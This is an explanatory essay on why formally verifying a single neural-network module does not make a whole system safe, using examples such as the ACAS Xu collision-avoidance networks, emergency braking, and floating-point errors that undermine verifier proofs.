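# Why verifying one learned module does not make the whole system safe

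## What a proof about one learned module establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a specified set, instead of running the program on examples and checking the results. Engineers developed it for hand-written software, and over roughly the last ten years researchers have extended it to neural networks. A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to data.

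A neural network is usually one part of a larger machine. In a car, it may estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead from a camera image, while ordinary code decides when to brake and hydraulics press the pads. The network is a learned module, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Researchers can now prove quite strong things about individual learned modules. The people who buy or regulate the machine want to know whether it will hurt anyone. Whether a proof about one module can answer that question depends first on what exactly it proves.

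### The form of the claim

A network N takes a list of numbers x (pixel brightnesses, say, or speeds and angles) and computes another list, N(x). Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, survey a large family of proof methods under a single form of claim:

for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

A specification states exactly what must be proved, which is that for every input in a set X, the network's output is in a set Y of permitted outputs. A verifier is a program that takes the network and the specification and searches for either a proof of this property or a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. A proof of the property gives a module-level guarantee.

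Unlike testing, a proof covers every input in a given set. A million test pictures are still a sample, and a network that does well on them may do badly on the next picture. A verifier can cover an infinite set because it analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of checking one input at a time. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

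*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the yearly competition for such verifiers, and one of the test problems is close to the car example. It uses two networks in series. The first draws a camera picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, with four further numbers controlling the scenery, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that for all requested distances in a short interval, and all scenery settings in a small range, the estimate stays within a slightly longer interval around the same centre. X is therefore a small box in five dimensions. It covers only pictures that the drawing network can produce, which may not include the view through a real windscreen. But using the drawing network makes it possible to write a specification, since nobody can write down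 the set of all pictures that show a car twenty metres ahead.

That difficulty is general. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe says engineers have an "actionable specification" when they can refine a requirement into a precise relation between inputs and outputs, and asks what could count as one for a classifier of bird pictures. The developers may have many gigabytes of examples and still have no definition of a hummingbird. Engineers can write actionable specifications for tasks they already knew how to solve by conventional means, such as collision avoidance between aircraft, but mostly cannot for perception, where learning has the most to offer. The properties people prove are therefore largely those they know how to write down, which may not be the ones that safety depends on.

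### Sound and complete methods

A verifier returns one of three answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds", and complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. Anyone who relies on a guarantee needs soundness. Incompleteness is mainly a problem for the developer, because an incomplete method may fail to verify a network that satisfies the property.

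A network with two neurons is enough to see the difference. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x anywhere in [0, 1],

and let the claim be that y never exceeds 0.5. The crudest sound method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity by its lowest and highest possible values and carries those forward:

- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
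- The difference is at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

The result, y in [−0.5, 1], is true but cannot settle the claim, because the upper bound of 1 is above 0.5, so the answer is "unknown". That upper bound combines ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which requires x to be 0.5 or less. No single x meets both conditions, but interval arithmetic does not account for the two neurons sharing an input.

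An exact method keeps that fact and checks separately the cases where the second neuron is off and on. If x is at most 0.5, the second term is zero and y = x. If x is above 0.5, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is [0, 0.5], so the claim holds.

An intermediate approach, described by Everett (2021) in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, is to cut the input set into pieces and bound each piece separately. In the example, interval arithmetic on a piece of width w to the right of 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.5 + w. Splitting [0, 1] into ten equal pieces therefore proves that y is at most 0.6, and splitting it into a hundred proves that y is at most 0.51. No finite number of pieces proves the original claim, because that claim has no slack. When a claim has some slack, coarse methods can often prove it if the input set is split this way.

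Exact verification takes time because each neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a standard test for verifiers, are small, but each has 300 neurons, so the worst case is 2^300, or about 10^90, cases. Real verifiers rule out most cases without checking them individually, but the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Approximate methods are appealing because they can be faster, but as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out, when one fails to find a proof, the user does not learn whether the property is true.

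The best current tools combine the two, computing fast bounds first and splitting the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. This is impressive, but it doesn't predict how the tool would perform on an arbitrary network, because the entrants voted on which problems belonged in the main track and some proposers had shrunk their networks to make them feasible to verify. The vision transformers (a type of image network) in the set have fewer than 80,000 weights.

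A verification method can be sound on paper while the software that implements it has bugs. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer, against 10 awarded for a correct one, and include some problems only to expose verifier errors. In 2026 the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner returned one. Ladner and colleagues do not break these counts down, so it is unclear how many were false proofs, the errors that matter to someone relying on a guarantee. A result labelled "verified" may also rest on sampling instead of a proof. Another entrant, SobolBox, infers that a property holds from a search over sampled inputs, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

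### Local robustness

Much of the literature concerns one special case. Take a single data point x₀, for instance one labelled photograph. Let X be a small ball around it, and let Y be the set of outputs that leave the label unchanged:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, N(x) gives the same label as N(x₀).

A network with this property is locally robust at x₀. The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is commonly the largest change to any one number in the list, so ε = 2/255 allows every colour value of every pixel to change independently by up to two of its 255 steps. Researchers took up the property because they found that changes too slight for a person to notice could alter an image classifier's label. Goodloe adds that the property is popular partly because it is one of the few actionable specifications anyone has for such networks.

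The formula does not require N(x₀) to be correct. A classifier that labels a picture of a lorry as a bridge, and keeps that label under every small change, is locally robust at that picture. Liu and colleagues require correctness by putting the desired label into Y. Competitions also require it when they report "certified accuracy", the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves the correct label throughout the ball.

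The small size of each ball is a harder limitation to overcome. One of the classifiers in the 2026 competition labels 83.54% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. At ε = 2/255 its certified accuracy is 66.04%, and a further 6.58% of the pictures remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The proofs cover 6,604 balls. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so one ball fills at most (4/255)^3072, or about 10^−5543, of the space of possible pictures, although this fraction is an unfair measure of coverage because most of that space is visual static that no camera will produce. Two photographs of the same street taken a second apart will usually differ by more than two brightness steps somewhere, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all 6,604 balls. If new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, the 66.04% supports an estimate that a verifier would succeed on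 about two in three of them, but it would have to be run on each one.

Other specifications cover a much larger region. In the same competition, a set of control problems with two to six state variables takes X to be the entire bounded space of states the controlled system can be in. A guarantee of this kind has no gaps between data points, but it does not apply outside that space. It also depends on a model of how the controlled system moves, which the proposers have built into the network under test.

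### Reliability and safety

Suppose a sound, bug-free verifier has proved that the module meets its specification on a wide range of inputs. The module is then reliable on those inputs. Reliability is different from safety, which means that the system causes no harm.

Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for nearly 40 years, illustrates the difference between reliability and safety in a column in Communications of the ACM. If someone in a large deserted area points a gun away from himself and fires, the gun works and nobody is hurt. If he does the same thing in a crowded mall, the gun is just as reliable, but firing it is extremely dangerous. Even a thorough analysis of the gun could not have detected this danger, because it comes from the people nearby.

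A module can also be unreliable without making the system unsafe. A gun that jams in a mall is unreliable, but it hurts nobody. If the car's distance module reports every gap as two metres shorter than it is, it violates any reasonable accuracy specification, but the car just stops early. That is harmless in an empty car park, though perhaps not with a lorry close behind.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm in some surroundings. On Leveson's account, parts that all work as specified can still create a hazard by interacting badly, and a component failure may not create one because the rest of the system may absorb it. The standards for road vehicles make a similar distinction. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that established standards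 such as ISO 26262 concentrate on malfunctions, and that ISO 21448 exists because limited performance or an incomplete specification can also create hazards when nothing malfunctions.

Leveson goes further. She reports that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements, and that formal verification would have prevented none of them. This is strong evidence, but it may not apply to learned modules. Accident reports leave out the accidents that careful implementation prevented. A learned module is also trained on examples instead of being written to meet a requirement, so it can err without a bug, as the classifier above does on about one test picture in six. Bensalem and colleagues consider failures of learned models so easy to find that they doubt a perfect one exists for any real application.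 If they are right, a proof about a learned module removes a source of error that is common in such modules but comparatively rare in well-made conventional software. Leveson's logical point does not depend on her accident record, though. A formal proof relates one formal model to another, and no complete formal model of a road or a chemical plant exists.

### From the module to the system

The inference from a module-level guarantee to a safe system needs at least four premises besides the proof itself.

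1. The running module computes the function that the verifier examined.
2. The inputs met in operation lie in X, and the property is the right one to demand there.
3. The other parts of the system, including the people and the physical equipment, behave as the argument assumes.
4. The guarantee and these assumptions together exclude every hazard.

Therefore the system is safe.

The two-neuron function can illustrate what each premise contributes. Suppose it controls the brake of a warehouse cart, where x is the speed in metres per second and y is the fraction of full braking force, and engineers have calculated that the cart stops in time if y is at least x/2. For speeds up to 0.5, the function gives y = x, which is at least x/2. Above that, it gives a constant 0.5, which is at least x/2 for speeds up to 1. So the specification "for every x in [0, 1], y is at least x/2" is true, and an exact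 verifier will prove it.

If a technician loads a file of weights from an earlier training run, with 0.4 in place of 0.5, braking levels off at 0.4 and falls short at every speed above 0.8, so premise 1 fails. Much smaller discrepancies can also matter, at least in principle, because many verifiers model the computation with exact real numbers, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs very close to the boundary of a property, the verdict can depend on the details of execution.

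Either part of premise 2 can fail. The cart may run down a ramp and reach 1.2 metres per second, where the function still gives 0.5 but the rule requires 0.6. Or the speed may stay within bounds but the floor may be wet, so that x/2 is no longer enough to stop the cart. In the second case, the module satisfies its specification, but the specification is wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) distinguishes verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly given its specification, from validation, which checks whether they specified the right system.

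Premise 3 fails if a worn brake pad delivers half the force that the module commands. Premise 4 can fail even when the other three hold. With the right weights in the module, a dry floor and new brake pads, the cart may stop exactly where it should. Its load could still slide off onto someone's foot, and the proof would not cover that injury if the engineers had listed only collisions as hazards.

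The proof is still valid after any of these mishaps, because the original function still gives at least x/2 for every x in [0, 1]. But when a premise fails, the conclusion about safety loses its support. That conclusion may still be true. For example, the cart on the ramp may run into a rubber buffer and do no damage, but then people are safe because of the buffer, not the guarantee.

Premise 4 connects facts about the parts to a claim about the whole, and a proof about one module does nothing to support it. The objection that the argument is valid only because premise 4 assumes nothing bad can happen is therefore partly fair. Separating the premises is still useful because they need different evidence. Premise 1 is about software, and at least part of it is open to further proof. Premise 2 is about the world, so it needs observation, and it is harder to establish when the module's output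 affects its next input, as a brake command does. Engineers can turn some of the assumptions in premises 2 and 3 into explicit contracts between the parts. Premise 4 needs a list of hazards and some reason to think the list is complete. The Future of Life Institute treated the step from parts to whole as conditional, saying that very large systems could carry certain safety guarantees if theories for extending verified properties from components to entire systems hold.

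## Why a module that meets its specification can still take part in an accident

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. Its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The car starts braking when the measured distance falls to 27 metres, and its designers have proved that the distance module's error never exceeds 1 metre. At worst, the lorry is actually 26 metres away when braking begins, and the car stops with 1 metre to spare.

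Now suppose another part of the car, perhaps a message queue between two computers, delays the brake command by a tenth of a second. The car covers 2 metres in that time, which leaves 24 metres for braking. It is still moving at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 metres per second when it reaches the lorry, even though the distance module met the specification it was proved to satisfy.

The measurement error and the delay cause this crash together. With a perfect measurement, the delayed car has exactly 25 metres left and just stops. If the error is e metres and the delay is d seconds, the car stops in time when 27 − e − 20d is at least 25, so e + 20d must be at most 2, but the proof bounds only e. A more accurate module would help a little, but even with the error bound halved to 0.5 metres, the car would hit the lorry at 2.8 metres per second.

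If the designers had stated an assumption that the brakes act at once, the delay would make that assumption about the other parts false. If nobody thought about delay, all their stated assumptions may be true, and the mistake is instead in the last of the four premises, that the guarantee and the stated assumptions together exclude every hazard.

That sum has two terms, and an engineer could work it out by hand. The last premise is much harder to check when a module makes a new decision every second and each decision changes the situation it faces next. The best-studied case is a set of networks for keeping aircraft apart.

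### Proofs about a single decision

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the position and speed of its drone with those of another aircraft, the intruder, and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn is needed), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second. Its developers computed the best advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore fitted 45 small neural networks to the table, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and relative heading,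 and the speeds of the two aircraft.

These are the 300-neuron networks that became a standard test for verifiers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of them with the verifier that gives the paper its name. The results were mixed:

- A turn is commanded if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This held on all 42 networks tested.
- A turn is commanded if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone. This also held on all 42.
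- If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold (a low score is good). The verifier proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on 4.
- Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory. This held on 1 network and failed on 35.
- Of six properties that each concerned one network, four held, one failed and one timed out.

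Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. They planned to retrain the network behind the remaining failure. The networks therefore met a good part of their specification, but not all of it. The 35 failures suggest that people who write such properties may not know beforehand which ones are necessary for safety.

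The property about an approaching intruder, which sounds the most like collision avoidance, applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft are then closing at 1,940 feet per second or more and will meet in less than a second. A strong turn held for that long moves the drone about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same height, so if the two aircraft are level, they will have one whatever the network outputs. The property is true and reasonable to require, but it does not establish whether the system ordered a turn early enough to matter.

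In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) call this kind of analysis open-loop verification, which concerns a network's inputs and outputs alone. Closed-loop verification concerns the network and the physical system together, with each output changing the next input. Open-loop properties alone don't establish a closed-loop one. Even if they covered every possible encounter, they would only specify which advisory the networks give in each. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on where each advisory takes them and what the networks output there. Katz and colleagues were aware of this, and left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

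Aviation engineers normally refine the requirements on a system into a complete specification for each part. Here, that would mean working out which outputs are needed for separation and requiring exactly those. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this step usually fails for a neural network, because its developers, like those of the bird classifier, have only examples to go by. It proposes skipping the network's specification and analysing a model of the whole system instead.

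### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the full range of speeds and angles on which the networks had been trained. They made the problem as easy for the system as they reasonably could. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the networks are not yet active. A collision means that the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

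Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collisions, a method known as backward reachability, instead of taking the obvious approach of searching forwards from all possible starting states.

1. List all collision states and cut them into pieces. Each piece is a small range of positions, speeds and headings, together with the last advisory and a note of whether the aircraft were level throughout or closing vertically. The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces.
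2. Take one piece and run the equations of flight backwards for one second, using the turn that the last advisory orders. This gives the exact set of states from which that turn leads into the piece.
3. Check whether the networks would really have ordered that turn there. The active network depends on the advisory before, so try all five possibilities, and throw away the states in which the output is a different advisory.
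4. If any remaining states are more than 60,760 feet apart, they are legitimate starts, and the search has found a route from a start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second from the states that remain.
5. If nothing remains on any branch, no start leads to that piece. If this is true of every piece, the system is safe.

To avoid checking infinitely many states in Step 3, Bak and Tran change the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. All states in a grid cell then get the same advisory, so the network only has to run once per cell. A safety proof applies only to this modified system, which they call the quantized system. If they find a collision, though, they can replay it from the same starting point with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the collision disappears in the replay, they make the grid finer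 and search again.

One of the collisions, traced backward, illustrates the procedure. At the end, the aircraft were 309 feet apart. One second earlier, they were 765 feet apart and the network's advisory was a strong right turn. A second before that, they were 1,726 feet apart with the same advisory. Fifty-eight steps back, they were 62,001 feet apart and the networks were not yet active.

The method never looks inside a network, so the size of the network hardly matters. The number of inputs matters a great deal, because the number of grid cells multiplies with each one. Five inputs are manageable, but a camera picture would not be. Forward methods have their own trouble: they usually keep track of a set somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess grows at every step. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out an odd consequence. A controller that updates more often normally steers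 better, but existing methods can prove it safe over a smaller area, since there are more steps in which the excess can build up. (Proofs that cover unlimited time need further ideas, which come later with contracts.)

### Four collisions and their causes

The first search, on a coarse grid, usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With that restriction and a finer grid, they proved the quantized system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. They found a collision in the range just below, from 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

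They also fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, as an earlier study of a simpler system had done, and proved in about a minute that the quantized system is safe at those speeds. Although this proof covers the whole closed loop, the same system collides when the drone flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. A proof about the whole loop, like a proof about one module, guarantees safety only for the inputs it covers.

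Bak and Tran publish second-by-second records of four collisions.

| What happened | Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but still collided | 140.4 | 1,113.2 | 309.3 |
| Turned back into the intruder's path | 114.3 | 1,100.3 | 253.5 |
| Kept turning right to the end | 964.1 | 1,198.4 | 498.5 |
| Reversed its turn when the angle input jumped | 110.8 | 390.1 | 470.9 |

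In the collision at the top of the table, the system orders a weak right turn in the first second that the intruder is within range, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that the activation range is too short, and that a longer one, probably with retrained networks, would allow an earlier turn. But given the recorded positions and speeds and the same flight model, a strong right turn begun at the same moment and held would have taken the drone past the intruder at a distance of about 4,000 feet, and a strong left turn at more than 6,000. The weak right turn happened to carry the drone along the intruder's path instead of away from it. So the range may not have been the decisive fault here, although a longer one would leave more margin for poor choices.

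The turn back into the intruder's path is more worrying. The intruder is coming up from behind, and the drone is already clear of its line of flight. If the drone had flown straight, the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away. Instead, the system orders a right turn for most of a minute, until the two meet. Bak and Tran use this case to criticise a common practice, judging such systems by counting collisions in many simulations with and without them. A system can do well by that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

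The fast drone ends up only a foot and a half inside the 500-foot limit, and Bak and Tran think the system could have avoided the collision by ending the right turn a few seconds earlier.

The slow intruder is the most instructive case for specification writers. The drone has been turning gently left for over a minute, with the intruder nearly straight behind it. Directions run from −180 to 180 degrees, so when the intruder crosses the line directly behind the drone, the angle that the network receives jumps from −179.29 to 179.39, although the true change is just over one degree. In the same second, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collide 16 seconds later. Bak and Tran suspect, but do not prove, that the jump was the cause. The switch does seem to have mattered, because holding a weak left turn from the recorded state for the rest of the encounter would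 have kept the aircraft about 700 feet apart.

A local robustness proof would not have found this fault, because a small ball around −179.29 does not contain 179.39, although the two angles describe almost the same encounter. Engineers could add a property that requires the same advisory on both sides of the jump, or remove the jump by describing the intruder's position with two coordinates instead of an angle. The second repair is probably better, but it changes the module's inputs as well as the module.

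A better module could probably have prevented all four collisions, since in each case an advisory that the networks could already output would have helped. This doesn't show that one set of networks could prevent every collision within the present range. It is also unclear how anyone would have recognised the better module. The two properties that held on all 42 networks apply only when the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and it was flying slower than that in all four collisions. Recognising that a weak right turn at a distance of 59,661 feet is the wrong output requires a closed-loop calculation of where both aircraft will be 56 seconds later. It is also unclear whether training is to blame, because Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the lookup table, which may itself contain some of the bad advice.

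### Simulation, and the limits of the result

Ordinary testing could have missed some of these collisions. Earlier assessments of the networks simulated 1.5 million encounters with noisy sensors and estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in ten thousand. These simulations could not separate the effects of the noise from faults in the system. Bak and Tran repeated the exercise without noise, drawing the starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two cases. When the aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were closing vertically, there were seven collisions in 150 million encounters, an average of 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none.

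The simulations also missed whole classes of collision. In the simulated level encounters that ended in a collision, the intruder never flew slower than 927.6 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1. The fastest drone to collide in any simulation flew at 452.3 feet per second, while the search found a collision with a drone flying at 964.1. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft, but the averages it gives are clear.) Someone with only the simulation results might reasonably have concluded that the danger was confined to very fast intruders and very slow drones.

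None of these rates estimates the risk to real aircraft, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. An intruder at 1,113 feet per second is flying at about the speed of sound at sea level, but the fourth collision is more plausible, with a drone at 76 miles per hour and an intruder at 266. The results all come from an early prototype and a flight model in which aircraft turn instantly and never change speed, so they don't carry over to later versions of ACAS Xu.

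The simplifications weaken the safety proof more than they weaken the evidence of collisions. Bak and Tran check for a collision once a second. A collision found at one of these checks still counts, but an encounter that the proof counts as safe may include a near collision between checks. At a closing speed of 2,400 feet per second, two aircraft can cross the whole 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in less than half a second and be outside it at both checks. Clavière and colleagues had raised the same objection to an earlier closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could extend their method to continuous time.

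Dropping the favourable assumptions would probably make the results worse. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million simulations with intruders that fly straight and a million with intruders that turn steadily, drawing everything else from the full range. If their figures are percentages, as the column headings indicate, collisions rose from about 8 in a million with a straight-flying intruder to between 411 and 599 in a million with a turning one. The caption describes the figures as counts per million, but some are fractions, and a million simulations can't contain a fraction of a collision. Sheikhi and Bak also propose tests with position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. They believed that verifying the unmodified system over its full range was beyond the tools then available.

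### Errors that do no harm

A module can also violate its specification without making the system unsafe. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studied a simulated emergency-braking system in which radar measures distances up to 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier detects obstacles farther away. They wanted to find the classifier's dangerous mistakes without searching every possible picture.

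For each combination of initial speed and distance, Dreossi and colleagues run the system twice, once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If the car avoids the obstacle even with the classifier that is always wrong, the real classifier's mistakes do not matter there. If the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, no improvement to the classifier can help. The real classifier can affect the outcome only where the two runs differ, which they call the region of uncertainty. They search this region for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong and run the whole system on those.

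Even in that region, many of the mistakes were harmless. At 25 miles per hour and 40 metres from a stationary car, the system crashed when a well-known classifier, AlexNet, failed to detect the car. At the same speed and 45 metres, the classifier also failed to detect it, but the system stopped in time. The team reports three starting points that led to a crash and three that did not, which is too few to estimate a proportion. They also tested a mistake by a second classifier, Inception-v3, on a picture of a car less than 5 metres away. The mistake did not affect the outcome, because at that distance the system uses radar instead of the classifier.

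The rest of the system determines how many of a module's mistakes are harmless. In another simulation by Dreossi and colleagues, a car had to brake for cows, and only a camera network could trigger the brake. The network was right on 95% of its validation pictures. When the team ran the simulation with pictures that the network got wrong, most of them led to a collision. Far more of the network's errors affected the car's braking because it had no radar to fall back on.

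Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, applied backward reachability to a vision system of this kind. A simulated Cessna taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, and a network estimates its position and heading from a camera on the wing. They divided the possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million points, ran the network on a simulated picture at each one, and computed which starting points end with the aircraft off the runway. Then they repeated the calculation with perfect estimates. The results are only as good as the grid and the simulator. From some starting points the aircraft leaves the runway even with perfect estimates, so a better network could not prevent those failures. The network's estimates add more such points, especially near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft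 is there and pointing outwards, the camera captures only a small part of the runway and the estimates are poor.

A two-metre error in an aircraft's estimated position is tolerable near the centre line but may be disastrous at the edge. A specification that demands the same accuracy everywhere would reject some networks for harmless errors and could still accept one that steers the aircraft onto the grass.

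## How the rest of the codebase affects a verified module

A learned module is usually a small part of the software it runs in. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on Google engineers' experience of running machine-learning systems. They suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which carries data into and out of general-purpose learning packages. These percentages are a rough guess, since the paper gives examples instead of measurements.

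Premise 1 fails if the surrounding code makes the running module compute a different function from the one the verifier examined. Premise 3 fails if the surrounding code behaves in some other way the safety argument did not allow for. Either failure can come from code that trains the module, prepares its inputs, carries out its arithmetic, configures it or uses its outputs.

### Training code and data pipelines

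Training code produces the weights that the verifier examines, but a proof about fixed weights does not depend on how they were produced. Sculley and colleagues describe an input that was logged incorrectly for a few days. A network trained on those records may perform worse, but anything a sound verifier proves about it is still true.

The proof stops applying when someone retrains the module, because new weights define a new function. If the distribution of one input changes, retraining may also alter the weights on all the others, an effect Sculley and colleagues call entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything."

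For example, suppose a module estimates distance by taking a weighted average of a radar reading and a camera reading, and training picks the weights that minimise the average squared error. If the two sensors have independent errors of the same typical size, each gets a weight of 0.5. A verifier can then prove that when the radar is exact and the camera is wrong by up to 2 metres, the estimate is wrong by at most 1 metre.

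Now the manufacturer switches to a cheaper radar with errors twice as large. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so retraining gives the radar a weight of 0.2 and the camera 0.8. A camera error of 2 metres then shifts the estimate by 1.6 metres, and the property about camera errors no longer holds, even though the camera has not changed.

In a network with thousands of weights, nobody can tell by inspection which properties have survived retraining. A simple remedy, at least for small networks, is to rerun the verifier after every training run and attach each proof to one exact file of weights.

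Data errors can also get into the specification. If the data pipeline mislabels a picture and a local robustness specification copies the label, the verifier may prove that the network gives the wrong answer for every input in the ball around that picture. Retraining can introduce coverage gaps, because a model in use can influence which data its developers collect for the next version. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop.

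### Input preparation

Other code has to read the sensors, convert units, rescale the values and fill in any that are missing before the network receives the input x described in a specification. The proof does not cover this code.

Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adapted to a badly calibrated input signal. When the team that owns the signal corrects the calibration, the model suddenly performs worse. The same could happen to the warehouse cart, which stops in time if the braking fraction is at least half its speed in metres per second. Suppose its speed sensor reads 25% too high, so a true speed of 0.8 shows as 1.0. A module trained with this sensor learns to output 0.4 times the reading, which is exactly half the true speed. A verifier proves that the output is at least 0.4 times the reading for every reading from 0 to 1.25.

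Then someone repairs the sensor. At a true speed of 0.8, the reading is now 0.8 and the module outputs 0.32, but the cart needs 0.4. The cart now brakes too weakly at every speed. The proof is still valid for every reading, and all the readings are still in X, so a check for out-of-range inputs would raise no alarm. The repair changed the relation between the reading and the speed, which the proof did not cover.

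As a precaution, developers can give the module a frozen copy of the signal and move to a newer version only after testing it. Sculley and colleagues point out that the frozen copy may become out of date. Freezing also doesn't help when developers don't realise that the module uses a signal. In another example from Sculley and colleagues, a company keeps both old and new product numbers as inputs during a changeover, and a year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old ones, even though the model still depends on them for some products.

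### Numerical execution

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, fits exactly, but the next whole number that fits is 16,777,218.

Take the three numbers 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and add them in two different orders:

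- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216.
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

The exact answer is 1. Double precision has 53 significant binary digits, so both orders give 1, but the order matters again if 2^53 replaces 2^24. The result of a sum can therefore depend on both the order of its terms and the precision.

Each neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds of terms, and the network's weights do not fix the order of addition. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes together. When a graphics processor divides a sum among many units, the order may vary between runs.

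Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can overturn a verifier's result on an ordinary trained network. They trained classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and checked local robustness with MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be both sound and complete. They then looked for pictures that the proofs ruled out:

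1. Darken a test picture until the verifier only just certifies it as robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the picture in the surrounding ball at which the network comes closest to changing its label.
3. Make random changes of up to two ten-millionths at a time to that picture, without leaving the ball, until the network as it actually runs gives a different label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 pictures from each dataset, with five implementations of the convolution operation in the widely used PyTorch library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture that the verifier had declared impossible. Every implementation failed at least once on each dataset. An algorithm that gives up some accuracy for speed failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases, while the others each failed in 8 to 18.

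The darkening brings each picture to the edge of what the verifier will certify, so these are not failure rates for normal use. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds acted as a safety margin.

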